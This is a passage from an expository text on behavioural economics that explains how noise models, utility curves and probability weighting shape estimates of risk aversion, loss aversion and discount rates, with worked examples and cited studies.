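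Some utility curves don't force reversals, though reversals can still happen if the more risk-averse person is much noisier. One family has absolute risk aversion of 1/(α + βx), where everyone has the same β and people differ only in α. With β = 1 the curve is log(α + x), and the ratio of second derivatives stays below 1 at every x. Another family takes a weighted average of two fixed CRRA curves, or of two fixed CARA curves, and lets people differ only in the weight. If Anne put a weight of 0.8 on the more risk-averse curve and Bob 0.3, the ratio could not exceed 3.5. Expo-power utility, the flexible hybrid that Holt and Laury used, does force reversals.

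### Contextual utility and random parameters

Earlier remedies kept CRRA and CARA and changed the noise. Wilcox's contextual utility divides the utility gap by the difference between the utilities of the best and worst prizes in the pair:

P(S over R) = F(λ[U(S) − U(R)] / [u(best) − u(worst)])

In this formula λ measures precision, not loss aversion, so a higher value means less noise. The idea comes from experiments on perception, in which people confused tones more often when the set of tones covered a wider range.

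In Anne and Bob's $14 choice, the utility gap is 12% of the range for Anne and 5% for Bob. Tripling the prizes doesn't change either percentage, so if the two are equally precise, Anne always takes the sure amount more often. Wilcox shows that the more risk-averse person takes the safer option more often in any pair with three possible prizes where one option is a mean-preserving spread of the other, provided that this person is at least as precise. Apesteguia and Ballester found that this is not guaranteed for more complicated pairs. With CRRA, contextual utility also implies that multiplying all the prizes by the same number leaves choice probabilities unchanged, but Holt and Laury's subjects made more safe choices when the prizes grew.

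Apesteguia and Ballester recommend putting the noise in the preference itself. In a random-parameter model, a person draws a new value of ρ for each choice and then picks the better option without error. If ρ* is the value at which someone would be indifferent, and the draws follow a normal distribution with mean ρ and standard deviation σ, then

P(risky option) = Φ((ρ* − ρ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. In row 6 of Holt and Laury's list, ρ* is about 0.41. With σ at 0.3, Bob would take the risky gamble 64% of the time and Anne 10%. A higher average ρ always lowers this probability, because ρ* is the same for everyone, and the units of utility play no part. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, extended the analysis to choices over time.

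In the random-parameter model, no value of ρ can explain an error such as taking a sure $2.00 instead of a sure $3.85 in the last row of the Holt–Laury list. A single such answer makes the likelihood of all the person's answers zero, so analysts usually add a "tremble", a small probability of answering at random.

The model also becomes hard to compute when an analyst adds probability weighting and varies the prizes. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox found a workable version for only three of the four sets of prizes in an experiment by John Hey and Chris Orme.

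### Is every reversal a fault?

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, argue that critics of the standard models have asked for too much. A more risk-averse person does not always have a stronger preference for the safer option. Consider two gambles:

- Y pays $10 or $100 with equal probability.
- X pays $10 with probability ½, $50 with probability ¼ and $150 with probability ¼.

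X is a mean-preserving spread of Y, so every risk-averse person prefers Y. But an extremely risk-averse person cares almost only about the worst outcome, which is $10 in both, and so is nearly indifferent between them. With CARA utility, a person with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.005 would give up $2.43 to have Y instead of X. A person with a coefficient of 0.02 would give up $3.71, and one with a coefficient of 0.1 would give up 9 cents. If people make more mistakes when less is at stake, the most risk averse of these three should choose X most often. A rule that forbids this has to ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another.

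Keffert and Schweizer propose a weaker requirement. The probability of choosing the safer option should rise with risk aversion only in pairs where the amount people would pay to have it instead of the riskier one also rises. These pairs include choices between a sure amount and a gamble, and the rows of the Holt–Laury list. If the noise applies to certainty equivalents instead of utilities, CARA satisfies the requirement but CRRA does not.

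Their argument does not solve the problem for Anne and Bob, whose choices were all between a sure amount and a gamble. Anne would pay about $2.02 to avoid the coin flip for $6 or $22, and Bob would pay about 75 cents. Tripling the prizes triples both amounts. Utility noise reverses the order of Anne and Bob even though Anne's preference for the safe option is stronger at both scales.

Keffert and Schweizer also looked at how much the problem matters in practice, using data that Andersen and colleagues published in 2008. When they fitted CRRA with utility noise and gave everyone the same σ, the estimates of ρ fell in a narrow range. When they gave each person a separate σ, the estimates mostly agreed with those from other noise models.

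Estimating a separate σ for each person takes a lot of data, though. Wilcox simulated people whose preferences and noise never changed, fitted a model to 100 choices from each, and used it to predict 50 choices over other prizes. The true choice probabilities could have explained 60–70% of the variation between people in how often they chose the safe option. The fitted models explained barely 10%, and counting each person's safe choices in the first 100 predicted better.

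### One set of answers, three noise rules

Drichoutis and Lusk (2014), in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk*, used real answers to measure how much the noise rule matters. The answers came from the two Holt–Laury lists in the Ioannina experiment described earlier, one at the usual stakes and one with every prize five times as large. They dropped the 16 of 100 students who took the smaller sure prize in the last row, leaving 84 students with 20 choices each.

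They fitted one set of parameters to the whole group, assuming CRRA, under three noise rules. Besides the Fechnerian and contextual rules, they tried the Luce rule, which depends on the ratio of the two utilities and which Holt and Laury had used. To test prediction, they left out one student at a time, fitted the model to the others, and computed the log-likelihood of the missing student's answers. These are the results, with the probit version of the first two rules:

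| | Fechnerian | Contextual | Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ, expected utility | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ρ, rank-dependent utility | 0.65 | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Weighting parameter γ (1 means no weighting) | 0.91 | 3.35 | 0.37 |
| Out-of-sample log-likelihood, expected utility | −759.0 | −733.9 | −759.8 |
| Out-of-sample log-likelihood, rank-dependent utility | −759.4 | −714.0 | −707.1 |

Under expected utility, the noise rule changes the estimate of ρ only a little. With probability weighting in the model, the same answers imply a utility curve that is clearly risk averse, almost straight or strongly risk seeking, depending on the rule. Whether weighting seems to matter also depends on the noise rule. Adding weighting does not improve predictions under the Fechnerian rule, but it improves the log-likelihood by more than 50 points under the Luce rule.

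The first two columns differ only because the two rules connect the low-stakes list to the high-stakes list differently. Within a list, every row uses the same four prizes, so dividing by the range of utilities makes no difference. Under the contextual rule, the students should be equally consistent on both lists. Under the Fechnerian rule, utility gaps grow by a factor of 5^(1−ρ) at the higher stakes while the noise stays the same. If ρ were near zero, the gaps would be about five times as large relative to the noise, and the students should choose much more consistently. The Fechnerian estimate of ρ thus depends partly on noise, specifically on how the students' consistency changed with the stakes.

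Better prediction does not show which preference is right. With weighting, the contextual and Luce rules give the students' choices an average probability of about 65% and 66%, so two very different utility curves predict almost equally well. A mixture, in which some choices follow expected utility and others rank-dependent utility, did slightly better than either theory alone when Drichoutis and Lusk combined it with contextual noise. But the estimated share of choices that follow expected utility was 32% with the probit curve and 6% with the logit curve, even though switching between those curves barely changed ρ in the single-theory models.

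### Noise and risk aversion in the same person

When analysts estimate both ρ and precision for each person, the two are often closely related. Wilcox did this for a 2001 experiment by Hey in which 53 people each made 500 choices over prizes from nothing to 150 pounds. Under CRRA with utility noise, the logarithm of a person's estimated precision rose almost linearly with ρ, at a slope of 4.24. Estimated precision was therefore about eight times as high for a person whose ρ was higher by 0.5.

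The units of utility could produce the whole relationship between risk aversion and precision, so the estimates don't show that cautious people are eight times as careful. Under CRRA, one more pound on top of z pounds adds z^(−ρ) to utility, so a higher ρ shrinks the utility gaps. Precision then has to grow by a factor of z^ρ to describe someone equally consistent. The slope of 4.24 in log precision corresponds to a z of 69 pounds, which is near the middle of the prizes.

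Counting how often people choose a mean-preserving spread avoids the problem of units. Sung and Wincelberg cite a 2017 experiment by Bruner in which more risk-averse people made this choice less often. This could happen even if everyone were equally careful, because someone close to risk neutral is nearly indifferent between the two options and so, with the same noise, will choose the riskier one more often. Some theories predict the opposite relationship. Khaw, Li and Woodford, for example, argue that people who perceive amounts less precisely will appear more risk averse.

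A newer approach separates lapses of attention from uncertainty about what one prefers. In Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, the model is

P(risky option) = E × Φ((ρ* − ρ)/σ) + (1 − E) × ½

where E is the probability that the person makes enough effort to choose the preferred option. It depends on the difference in average payoffs, the complexity of the task and how many choices have come before. The two kinds of noise leave different traces in the answers. Random variation in ρ causes inconsistency mainly when a person is close to indifferent, while inattention causes mistakes even when one option is far better.

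Belzil and Jagelka fitted the model to 55 choices by each of 1,224 Canadian high school seniors. Some tasks followed the Holt–Laury design and others used a more complex one. Leaving out inattention hardly changed the estimates of risk aversion on the simpler tasks, but it biased them by about 50% for the median student on the complex ones. The direction of the bias depended on the task and on the student's true risk aversion. Estimated effort also predicted scores on a test of adult literacy, which suggests that it measures something real about the students.

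Belzil and Jagelka found that utility noise and random-parameter noise gave matching distributions of risk aversion once the model included inattention. On these data, accounting for inattention mattered more than deciding where the remaining noise belonged. But they assumed CRRA and no probability weighting. Drichoutis and Lusk's estimates were also fairly stable without probability weighting, and diverged only when the model allowed for it.

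## Why do estimates of loss aversion disagree?

In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that the median person in a group of 25 graduate students weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. This is still the best-known estimate of the loss-aversion coefficient λ, and economists often use it in simulations of financial markets. *A parametric analysis of prospect theory's functionals for the general population* (Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen, 2009) lists earlier estimates that range from 1.07 to 3.2.

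Some of the spread may reflect real differences between people. But λ also depends on the formulas for utility and probability weighting. Suppose a person is indifferent between nothing and a coin flip that wins an amount G or loses an amount L. Setting the prospect-theory value of this gamble to zero gives

λ = [w⁺(½) / w⁻(½)] × [v(G) / v(L)]

The person's answer supplies only G and L. The analyst calculates the weights and values from formulas fitted to other answers, usually about gambles with only gains or only losses. The analyst cannot estimate λ from those gambles. In a gamble with only losses, λ multiplies every outcome and so has no effect on which option is better.

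### An estimate that depends on the currency

Tversky and Kahneman valued a gain of x as x^α and a loss of x as −λx^β. They estimated both exponents at 0.88, but the formula allows α and β to differ.

Suppose an analyst converts all the amounts from euros to a currency in which they are k times as large. The value of a gain becomes (kx)^α, or k^α·x^α, and the value of a loss becomes −λ′k^β·x^β, where λ′ is the coefficient in the new currency. The person's choices are the same as before, so losses must keep the same weight relative to gains. This means that λ′k^β/k^α = λ, or

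λ′ = λk^(α−β)

If the exponents on gains and losses are equal, the loss aversion coefficient λ does not depend on the unit of money. If they differ, the analyst can make λ as large or as small as they like by changing the unit.

When power utility has separate exponents for gains and losses, the estimate of λ, the loss aversion coefficient, can depend heavily on the unit of money. Using data from an experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries, analysts estimated a λ of 2.36 when they divided every amount by the highest prize, 1.01 when they used euros, and 0.48 when they converted the euros to Thai baht at 20 to the euro. The same answers could therefore be interpreted as strong loss aversion, no loss aversion or the opposite of loss aversion.

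The last two estimates imply that the gap between the exponents, α − β, is about −0.25, since 0.48/1.01 = 20^(α−β). This gap also explains the first estimate if the highest prize was about 30 euros, which is plausible because the experiment's mixed gamble had a 20-euro gain.

All three numbers are arithmetically correct, but they differ because each compares a loss and a gain of a different size. One raised to any power is one, so λ is the ratio between the value of losing one unit and the value of gaining one unit. For any other amount z, the ratio is λz^(β−α). For these students it was about 1.01 × z^0.25 with z in euros, which is 2.36 at about 30 euros and 0.48 at 5 cents, the value of one baht. The losses in the mixed gamble ranged from 3 to 20 euros, so the 0.48 comes from extending the power curve to amounts far smaller than any the students considered.

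An average gap is rarely as wide as −0.25. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of utility curvature and probability weighting from 166 papers. Its averages correspond to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, a gap of −0.04. With that gap, converting dollars to cents would reduce a λ of 2 to about 1.66.

### What the remedies assume

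The simplest remedy is to require α and β to be equal. Of the 302 estimates of λ in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) that used power utility, 190 imposed this restriction. It makes λ independent of the currency and the size of the amounts, but it assumes that people's sensitivity to further losses fades at the same rate as their sensitivity to further gains.

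Balcombe, Bardsley and colleagues object in *Estimating Parametric Loss Aversion with Prospect Theory* that researchers often impose equal exponents only because doing so makes λ easier to interpret. They recommend testing the restriction instead. Others defend the restriction because estimating the two exponents separately can produce badly wrong values of λ.

Exponential utility is another solution. It values a gain of x as [1 − exp(−ax)]/a and a loss of x as −λ[1 − exp(−bx)]/b. When the amounts are multiplied by k, a and b are divided by k and the values of gains and losses are both multiplied by k, so λ stays the same even if a and b differ. However, an analyst who leaves out the division by a and b will get a loss aversion coefficient a/b times as large from the same data. Exponential utility also implies constant absolute risk aversion, with the ceiling on certainty equivalents described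 earlier.

As a third remedy, Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker proposed in 2005 to define loss aversion by the kink in the value function at the reference point. Their index is the function's slope just below zero divided by its slope just above zero. Changing the currency does not change this ratio. With exponential utility as written above, the index is λ.

The index works only if the ratio of the slope for losses to the slope for gains approaches a finite, positive value as amounts shrink to zero, and with power utility it may not. At an amount z, the ratio is (β/α)λz^(β−α), where α is the exponent for gains and β is the exponent for losses. As z shrinks, the ratio goes to zero if β is larger than α and grows without limit if β is smaller. In the estimates from the 30 countries, β is larger, which would imply that people care far less about tiny losses than about tiny gains.

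Even where the index exists, we may learn little from it about choices over real sums. Balcombe and colleagues describe two value functions that are linear for gains. In one, every loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. In the other, a loss of z counts 2 − exp(−sz) times as much, where s is a large number. If s is 10 per euro, the multiple is 1.10 for a loss of one cent and almost exactly 2 for a loss of one euro. The index is 2 for the first function and 1 for the second, although hardly any experiment could distinguish people with one from people with the other.

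### How large a loss?

Balcombe and colleagues suggest accepting that loss aversion may depend on the size of the amounts. They estimate the model in any convenient unit, then calculate the ratio between losses and gains at many sizes. They average these ratios, giving more weight to the sizes that matter most to the people in question, but the analyst has to choose those weights.

They tried this on 384 farmers in Ghana, each of whom made 32 choices between gambles over sums from 100 to 1,000 cedis. By their account, 1,000 cedis was about a year's income for such a farmer. The table gives the average λ and the share of farmers with a λ above 1:

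| Model | Size of the amounts compared | Average λ | Farmers above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, separate exponents | 100 cedis | 0.76 | 8% |
| Power, separate exponents | weighted, mean 500 cedis | 0.92 | 18% |
| Power, separate exponents | weighted, mean 1,000 cedis | 1.06 | 71% |
| Power, separate exponents | weighted, mean 2,000 cedis | 1.21 | 95% |
| Power, equal exponents | any | 0.98 | 28% |
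| Exponential, equal curvature | any | 1.58 | 72% |

The first four rows come from one fitted model. Its average exponents were 0.50 for gains and 0.70 for losses, so losses weigh more heavily relative to gains as the amounts grow. Under this model, most of the farmers are loss averse over a year's income but not over a tenth of it. The fourth row is the least reliable because it gives a lot of weight to amounts larger than any in the experiment.

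If the two power models were equally plausible beforehand, the data would make the one with separate exponents more than a billion times as probable as the other. The exponential model fitted worse than both. It produced higher values of λ largely because its utility curve bent more sharply, and the models differed much less in the certainty equivalents they implied than in λ. Comparing λ across studies that used different utility curves is therefore risky, even when each curve predicts well.

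Two features of the study make its low values less convincing as evidence about the farmers. The farmers received soap, candles or sweets in proportion to their winnings and never had to pay for a loss, which may have made losses easier to accept. Balcombe and colleagues also restricted each farmer's λ to between 0.5 and 3, with amounts measured in hundreds of cedis. If amounts were measured in single cedis, a farmer with the average parameters would have a λ of about 0.30, which is below the lower limit.

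In some datasets, loss aversion hardly depends on the size of the amounts. Booij and colleagues estimated similar exponents for gains and losses (0.86 and 0.83) in a large Dutch survey. With these exponents, making the amounts ten times as large changes the ratio of the utility of a loss to that of an equal gain by only about 7%. They also randomly assigned some people to questions with amounts ten times as large, and this made no detectable difference to λ.

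### Are women more loss averse than men?

The currency and the size of the amounts affect everyone's λ. The definition of loss aversion can also change how one group compares with another. In the 30-country experiment, for example, how women's loss aversion compared with men's depended on the definition used.

The analysts used the students' certainty equivalents for coin flips with only gains or only losses, and the students' answers to one mixed gamble. The mixed gamble offered an equal chance of winning 20 euros or losing an amount that the experimenters varied to find the largest loss each student would accept. Because every gamble was a coin flip, the analysts needed only the weight on a probability of one half and did not have to assume a whole weighting function. They used exponential utility, so the currency did not matter.

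They then calculated λ in four ways that are common in published research:

| Definition | Calculation | Compared with men, women are |
|---|---|---|
| Gain–loss ratio | G/L | more loss averse |
| Expected utility around a reference point | v(G)/v(L), with no probability weighting | less loss averse |
| Original prospect theory (1979) | v(G)/v(L), with equal weights on the gain and the loss | less loss averse |
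| Cumulative prospect theory (1992) | the full formula, with separate weights | not detectably different |

The second and third rows look alike but have different utility curves, because only the third allows for probability weighting over pure gains and pure losses.

Women appear more loss averse than men when gains and losses are compared in money, but less so when they are compared in utility. On average, men would accept an even chance of winning 20 euros or losing up to 11.36, while women would accept a loss of up to 10.75. The gain–loss ratio is therefore 1.76 for men and 1.86 for women. But women were also more cautious about gambles with no losses, which under the second definition reflects a more sharply curved utility function. With the estimated utility functions, the 20-euro gain is worth 16.18 units to men and 14.77 to women, and the largest losses they would accept are worth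 11.55 and 11.17 units. The gain–loss ratio in utility is therefore 1.40 for men and 1.32 for women.

In this model, a woman turns down the mixed gamble partly because she gets less utility from winning 20 euros, so less of her caution is attributed to loss aversion, λ. The full formula attributes much of the difference between women and men over pure gains to the weight on a 50% chance instead of to curvature. Using the full formula, the analysts found no significant difference in loss aversion.

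They reported that their findings held up under other utility functions. *Gender effects for loss aversion* (2024), a reconsideration of their work, found an alternative function with which women were more loss averse under all four definitions. The paper also tried a more flexible statistical method that lets parameters vary between individuals and handles noise better, but that alone did not resolve the contradiction.

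A utility function could make the four definitions agree simply by attributing less of the gender difference over pure gains to curvature, even if it is no closer to the truth. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the new function is the right one. The firmest finding is that these women took less risk in the mixed gamble. Booij and colleagues also estimated a λ about 0.25 higher for women, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test.

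### A bad weighting function can lower λ

Many analysts use a weighting function with only one parameter, which sets both how strongly the function bends and how high it lies overall, although people may differ in each independently. Booij and colleagues suspected that this restriction had lowered some published values of λ. They pointed to Harrison and Rutström and to Donkers and colleagues, who had used such functions and found sharply curved utility and little loss aversion.

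The formula for λ makes the suspicion plausible. If the exponents are equal and the gain and the loss have equal weights, λ is (G/L)^α. Consider someone who needs a possible gain of 2 euros for every euro they might lose. Their λ is 1.82 if α is 0.86, as Booij and colleagues found for gains. It is 1.64 if α is 0.71, as Harrison and Rutström estimated, and 1.53 if α is 0.61, as Donkers and colleagues estimated. As on the Holt–Laury list, any caution that the weighting function doesn't capture appears as extra curvature, which lowers the estimated exponent and therefore λ.

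But a wrong weighting function can also raise the estimate of λ. The two studies assumed the same weighting for gains and losses. Booij and colleagues estimated that people gave a 50% chance a weight of 0.436 for a gain and 0.505 for a loss. The ratio of these weights is 0.86, so an otherwise correct analysis that sets it to 1 will overstate λ by about 16%. Whether the final estimate is too high or too low depends on which mistake is larger.

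Booij and colleagues inferred the bias by comparing studies with different people and tasks, so it remains a conjecture. In their own study, they avoided part of the problem by estimating utility first, from questions in which the probability weights cancel out, and only then estimating the weights and λ. They estimated λ at 1.58, using the 438 people who gave usable answers to the relevant questions.

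Estimating one set of parameters for the whole group also seems to have affected the result. An earlier analysis of the same survey calculated λ separately for each person, without assuming a utility curve, and found an average of 1.87.

### How far do modelling choices explain the spread?

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to combine the evidence, covering 607 estimates from 150 articles. It puts the average λ at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 is above that range, but that doesn't make it an outlier, because the range describes the average across papers. Individual papers vary much more, with a standard deviation between papers estimated at about 0.74 in the 2021 version.

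Two other meta-analyses found lower averages. Neumann and Böckenholt examined 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands and obtained 1.49 from a basic model and 1.73 from one that accounted for differences between the studies. Walasek and colleagues fitted the same model, with power utility and equal exponents, to the original data from 17 articles on mixed gambles and obtained an average of 1.31.

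Brown and colleagues related estimates of λ to the features of each study, and the choice between power, exponential and linear utility seemed to make little difference. Together, all the features they recorded, including the subjects, the rewards and the type of task, explained only 14.4% of the variation between estimates.

That result is compatible with large effects in particular datasets. The analysis compared studies that differed in many other ways, and it could detect only effects that pushed λ in the same direction across studies. Power utility with separate exponents can raise or lower λ, depending on the unit of measurement and on which exponent is larger, so its effects may cancel out on average. The differences are clear when analysts fit different models to the same data. Among the Ghanaian farmers, switching from power to exponential utility raised the average λ from 0.98 to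 1.58, even though each model assumed equal curvature for gains and losses.

How researchers summarize their results has an equally large effect. In 85 cases, Brown and colleagues had both the mean and the median of λ across individuals. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Since λ is a ratio, it cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a few very high values can pull up the mean. If one person counts losses double and another counts gains double, their values of λ are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the two people are exact opposites.

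Walasek and colleagues still found large differences between studies after fitting the same model to every dataset, so modelling choices are not the whole explanation. Some of these differences may come from the gambles used. *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains* describes a 2015 experiment in which Walasek and Stewart made estimated loss aversion disappear or even reverse by changing the range of gains and losses in a set of coin flips. The paper, which replies to a critique by André and De Langhe, concludes that λ is not a reliable measure of loss aversion.

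Presentation also seems to matter, at least for small sums. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, describes work by Zeif and Yechiam (2022). They reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion using its original method. But when they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, in five studies with 2,001 people, they found no loss aversion for small amounts.

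Some evidence also suggests that loss aversion itself varies between groups of people. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, 60% accepted a coin flip to win 10 dollars or lose 12. Someone with linear utility who weights the two outcomes equally would accept only if λ were below about 0.83. University students in laboratories are less likely to take such gambles. Yet Brown and colleagues found higher values of λ in studies of the general population than in studies of students, so the difference between these groups may depend on the task.

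In the available comparisons, changing the model can move λ by as much as the typical difference between papers. A difference of 0.5 between two studies therefore doesn't by itself show that their subjects differ in loss aversion. The comparisons are not precise enough to separate the effect of modelling from all other causes.

### What if gains and losses interact?

Every prospect theory calculation of λ in this section assumes gain–loss separability. This means that the value of a mixed gamble is the value of its gains plus the value of its losses, and that a person values each part as they would in a pure gamble, one with only gains or only losses. The assumption lets an analyst estimate utility and weights from pure gambles and apply them to mixed ones.

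Baltussen and colleagues (2006) and Wu and Markle (2008) found in experiments that people violate this assumption. If it fails, the estimate of λ reflects any difference between mixed gambles and other gambles, including differences unrelated to disliking losses.

Suppose a person has linear utility and no special aversion to losses. In pure gambles, they give a 50% chance a weight of 0.5. In mixed gambles, they focus on the loss and give it a weight of 0.55, leaving 0.45 for the gain. They will accept an even chance of winning 20 euros or losing up to 16.36, because 0.45 × 20 = 0.55 × 16.36. An analyst who assumes separability will use the weights from the pure gambles and report a λ of 20/16.36, or 1.22.

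An experiment with a single mixed gamble, like the one in the 30 countries, cannot reveal this error, because once the analyst has fixed the utilities and weights, some value of λ will fit any answer perfectly. With several mixed gambles, the analyst can check whether one λ fits them all. If none does, separability or the assumed utility curve could be wrong, since a wrong curve can also make λ appear to change with the amounts.

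The gain–loss ratio requires none of these assumptions, and it is a sensible choice if the only goal is to predict who will accept a similar coin flip. But it measures overall caution about mixed gambles, so a person with a ratio of 1.8 may dislike losses, get little extra value from larger gains, or give too little weight to the chance of winning. Parameter-free methods, described later, are designed to separate these causes without assuming particular curves, though many still assume separability.

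## What does a measured discount rate depend on?

To measure impatience, experimenters usually offer people a choice between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Someone who is indifferent between 100 euros now and 120 euros in a year seems to discount the future at 20% a year. But in economic theory a discount rate applies to utility, not to money, so the analyst needs a utility curve to turn the answer into a rate.

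Let D be the weight the person gives to utility a year from now, so the annual discount rate is 1/D − 1. Indifference between 100 now and 120 in a year means that u(100) = D × u(120). If utility is proportional to the amount, D is 100/120 and the rate is 20%. If utility is the square root of the amount, then 10 = D × 10.95, so D is 0.913 and the rate is 9.5%. The rate is lower in the second case because the later payment, though 20% larger, gives only 9.5% more utility.

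The square-root calculation assumes that the person has nothing else to spend. Suppose they have another 1,000 euros at each date, whichever payment they take. Indifference then means

√1,100 + D√1,000 = √1,000 + D√1,120

This gives D = (√1,100 − √1,000) / (√1,120 − √1,000) = 0.837, and a rate of 19.4%. The correction has almost vanished, because the square-root curve is nearly straight between 1,000 and 1,120 euros. Economists call the other money background consumption, and the estimated rate depends heavily on it:

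| Background consumption at each date | Discount rate with square-root utility |
|---|---|
| nothing | 9.5% |
| €10 | 12.5% |
| €100 | 16.7% |
| €1,000 | 19.4% |

Asking the same person about other delays may not help. With power utility and no background consumption, indifference between y now and Y after t years means that

(1 + δ)ᵗ = (Y/y)^(1−ρ)

where δ (delta) is the discount rate and ρ is the curvature of utility. Someone with δ = 9.5% and ρ = 0.5 will give the same answer at every delay as someone with δ = 20% and ρ = 0. The analyst has to learn about the curvature from some other kind of choice.

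### Taking the curve from gambles

In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) used choices between gambles to estimate the utility curve. About 250 adult Danes made two sets of choices for real money, one between gambles and the other between a payment in a month's time and a larger payment up to two years after that. The researchers fitted both sets together with a single utility curve, so any uncertainty about the curve also widened the confidence interval for the discount rate. The estimated discount rate was 25.2% a year with linear utility and 10.1% with the curve from the gambles.

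Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014) repeated this in *Discounting Behavior* with a representative sample of 413 Danes, who made 40 choices of each kind. The estimate of ρ was 0.65, and the correction lowered the estimated discount rate from 18.3% to 8.9%.

These figures also depend on background consumption. Andersen and colleagues set it at 130 kroner, roughly what a Dane spends in a day on goods that don't last, and assumed that people spend each payment on the day they get it. Under those assumptions, a person who is indifferent between 1,500 kroner now and 1,775 in a year has a discount rate of 9.5%. If the same person would spread the spending of either payment over 30 days, the rate is about 16%, which removes most of the correction. The team had tested the one-day assumption on their earlier data by letting the spending period vary, and one day fitted best. But that test still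 used the same utility curve for choices between gambles and choices between payment dates.

### Is it the same curve?

Someone could plausibly care a great deal about avoiding bad luck and very little about whether money arrives evenly over time. The two concerns may differ because a gamble pays only one of its prizes, while a series of dated payments pays all of them.

Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?*, measured utility curves for time and for risk in the same people. For time, they asked what sum now was worth as much as one amount now plus another amount later. They varied the amounts but kept the delay the same, so the same unknown discount weight applied to every question and the shape of the discount function didn't matter. For risk, they asked for certainty equivalents and kept the probability the same, so that probability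 weighting wouldn't be mistaken for utility curvature. Andersen and colleagues (2008) risked that mistake by assuming expected utility.

The experiment included 68 students in Rotterdam, whose choices were hypothetical, and 52 in Paris, who each had a 1-in-20 chance of playing out one of the questions about gains for real. In Paris, the curve fitted to the gambles implies that 100 euros gave 69% as much utility as 200 euros. The curve fitted to the dated payments implies 49%, close to the 50% that a straight line would give. The Rotterdam results were similar. People with a sharply curved utility for gambles also did not tend to have a sharply curved utility for dated payments. The correlations for gains were 0.14 and −0.04. Noise in both measures could hide a real correlation in samples this small, but it would not easily explain why utility is more curved for gambles than for dated payments.

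The two tasks were not perfectly parallel, however. A certainty equivalent must lie between the two prizes, whereas the present value of two payments can be larger than either, so the questions covered different ranges of money. A later experiment with 122 students at the University of Sydney avoided this problem by turning the Holt–Laury list into a list of dated payments. In the first row, students chose between these options:

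- 17 dollars in one week and 20 dollars in 28 weeks
- 1 dollar in one week and 38 dollars in 28 weeks

Choosing the second option meant giving up 16 dollars to get 18 dollars later. The gap between the dates shrank from row to row, which raised the annual interest rate on waiting. In other lists, the option that paid more sooner had uneven payments, such as 33 dollars followed by 2. A student with linear utility would switch at the same row in every list, whatever their discount rate. A student who preferred even payments would switch at a later row when the option that paid more sooner was the even one.

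The students did prefer even payments, but only slightly. The median student chose the sooner option 13 times out of 20 when it was the more even one and 11.5 times when it wasn't. The estimate of ρ was 0.018 for dated payments and 0.547 for gambles. These are the discount rates that result from different sources for the curve:

| Source of the utility curve | Time choices used | Annual discount rate |
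|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be straight | one list | 62.2% |
| Gambles, assuming expected utility | one list | 6.5% |
| Gambles, allowing for probability weighting | one list | 10–11% |
| Assumed to be straight | all six lists | 63.9% |
| Choices over time | all six lists | 62.6% |

The curve from the gambles makes the students look far more patient than they were. The lowest interest rate offered was 25% a year, so people with a 6.5% discount rate and nearly linear utility for dated money would have chosen to wait in every row of the list. Individual estimates that used the shared curve predicted 68% of the students' choices over time, while estimates that assumed a straight line and used the same single list of time choices predicted 84%.

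The utility of consumption could still be curved. If students would spread 38 dollars over several weeks, their utility for dated money would look straight even if their utility for a day's spending curved sharply. But then they would also spread their winnings from gambles and be nearly risk neutral, which they were not. To predict choices between dated payments, researchers should estimate the utility curve from choices between dated payments. If the Danes were like these students, the correction of their discount rate from 18% to 9% was much too large.

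### Exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

So far, one number has stood for the discount rate at every delay. That is exponential discounting, in which utility after t years has the weight

D(t) = 1/(1 + δ)ᵗ

Hyperbolic discounting, in its simplest form, uses

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

and the annual rate falls smoothly as the delay grows. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives utility now a weight of one and all later utility

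D(t) = β/(1 + δ)ᵗ

where β (beta) is usually below one. The drop from 1 to β is called present bias. It applies once, to anything that isn't immediate, and after that the person discounts exponentially.

All three can fit the person who is indifferent between 100 euros now and 120 in a year. With linear utility, the annual discount rates they imply at different delays are:

| Discount function | 1 month | 1 year | 5 years |
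|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.9, δ = 8% | 282% | 20% | 10% |

Cheung (2024) explains that under exponential discounting, preferences do not change merely because time passes. The other two functions allow preferences to reverse. The quasi-hyperbolic person in the table would take 100 euros today over 105 in a month, but would rather have 105 euros in 13 months than 100 in 12. After a year, they will prefer the 100 euros. Economists use quasi-hyperbolic discounting to explain why people put off saving, exercise and unpleasant work they had planned to do.

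The choice of discount function also limits what an analyst can find. *Theory as data compression* (2026) compares a hyperbolic formula with one called constant sensitivity, D(t) = exp[−(at)ᵇ], which has the same number of parameters. The hyperbolic formula can only describe people whose impatience falls with delay, while constant sensitivity can also describe people whose impatience rises. An analyst who fits only the hyperbolic formula will therefore never report rising impatience, even if it is common.

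### What else can look like present bias?

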